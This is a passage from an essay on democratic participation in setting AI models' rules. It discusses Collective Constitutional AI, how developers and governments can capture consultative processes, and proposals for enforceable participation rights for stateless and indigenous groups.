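Someone still has to write the rules that set the floor. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare leaving such choices to experts with leaving them to the people affected. Experts cannot prove that their rules are right, because reasonable people disagree about values and even about whether there are correct answers. Giving everyone affected a say is meant to supply a political justification instead. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this is enough by itself, partly because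 it is unclear whether a model's values coerce its users. They suggest combining expert judgment with public input and safeguards against monopolies in AI. The experts would matter a great deal to small groups under this approach, because public input will mostly come from everyone else.

### Trials so far and the missing duty to comply

The best-known attempt to let the public write an AI model's rules is Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained a model on the result. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The trial did not test how to represent stateless people or indigenous peoples as groups, because it included only Americans and gave small groups no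 special place in the process.

Anthropic was also free to decide how much of the result to use. It later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. PRISM documented disagreement between people in many countries, but no developer has to train on it either. *The urban right to AI* warns that organizations can adopt the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda and the technology. A single stateless delegate on a company's advisory panel would easily become a token, since the company could advertise her presence and ignore what she said.

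Assemblies are also expensive to run. The 2021 Global Assembly needed more than 50 people, plus hosts and translators, to support discussions among 98 members. A developer that pays for such an assembly can choose the question, the experts and when to stop. Governments can also capture the process by pressuring local hosts or by setting up a friendly organization to fill a reserved seat, as the Kremlin's takeover of RAIPON's board showed.

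*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes replacing consultation with rights to participate that are enforceable through contracts, regulation or public purchasing conditions. A contract could, for example, require a developer to answer complaints within 60 days or to get a people's permission before using its recordings. Such rights would do more for small groups than another survey, but they would still depend on recognized states, which pass the regulations and run the courts. Te Hiku can sue in New Zealand over a breach of its licence, but a Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh has no comparable data to license and no government of her own to regulate on her behalf. She would need a law somewhere that lets people complain about an AI system regardless of nationality or residence.
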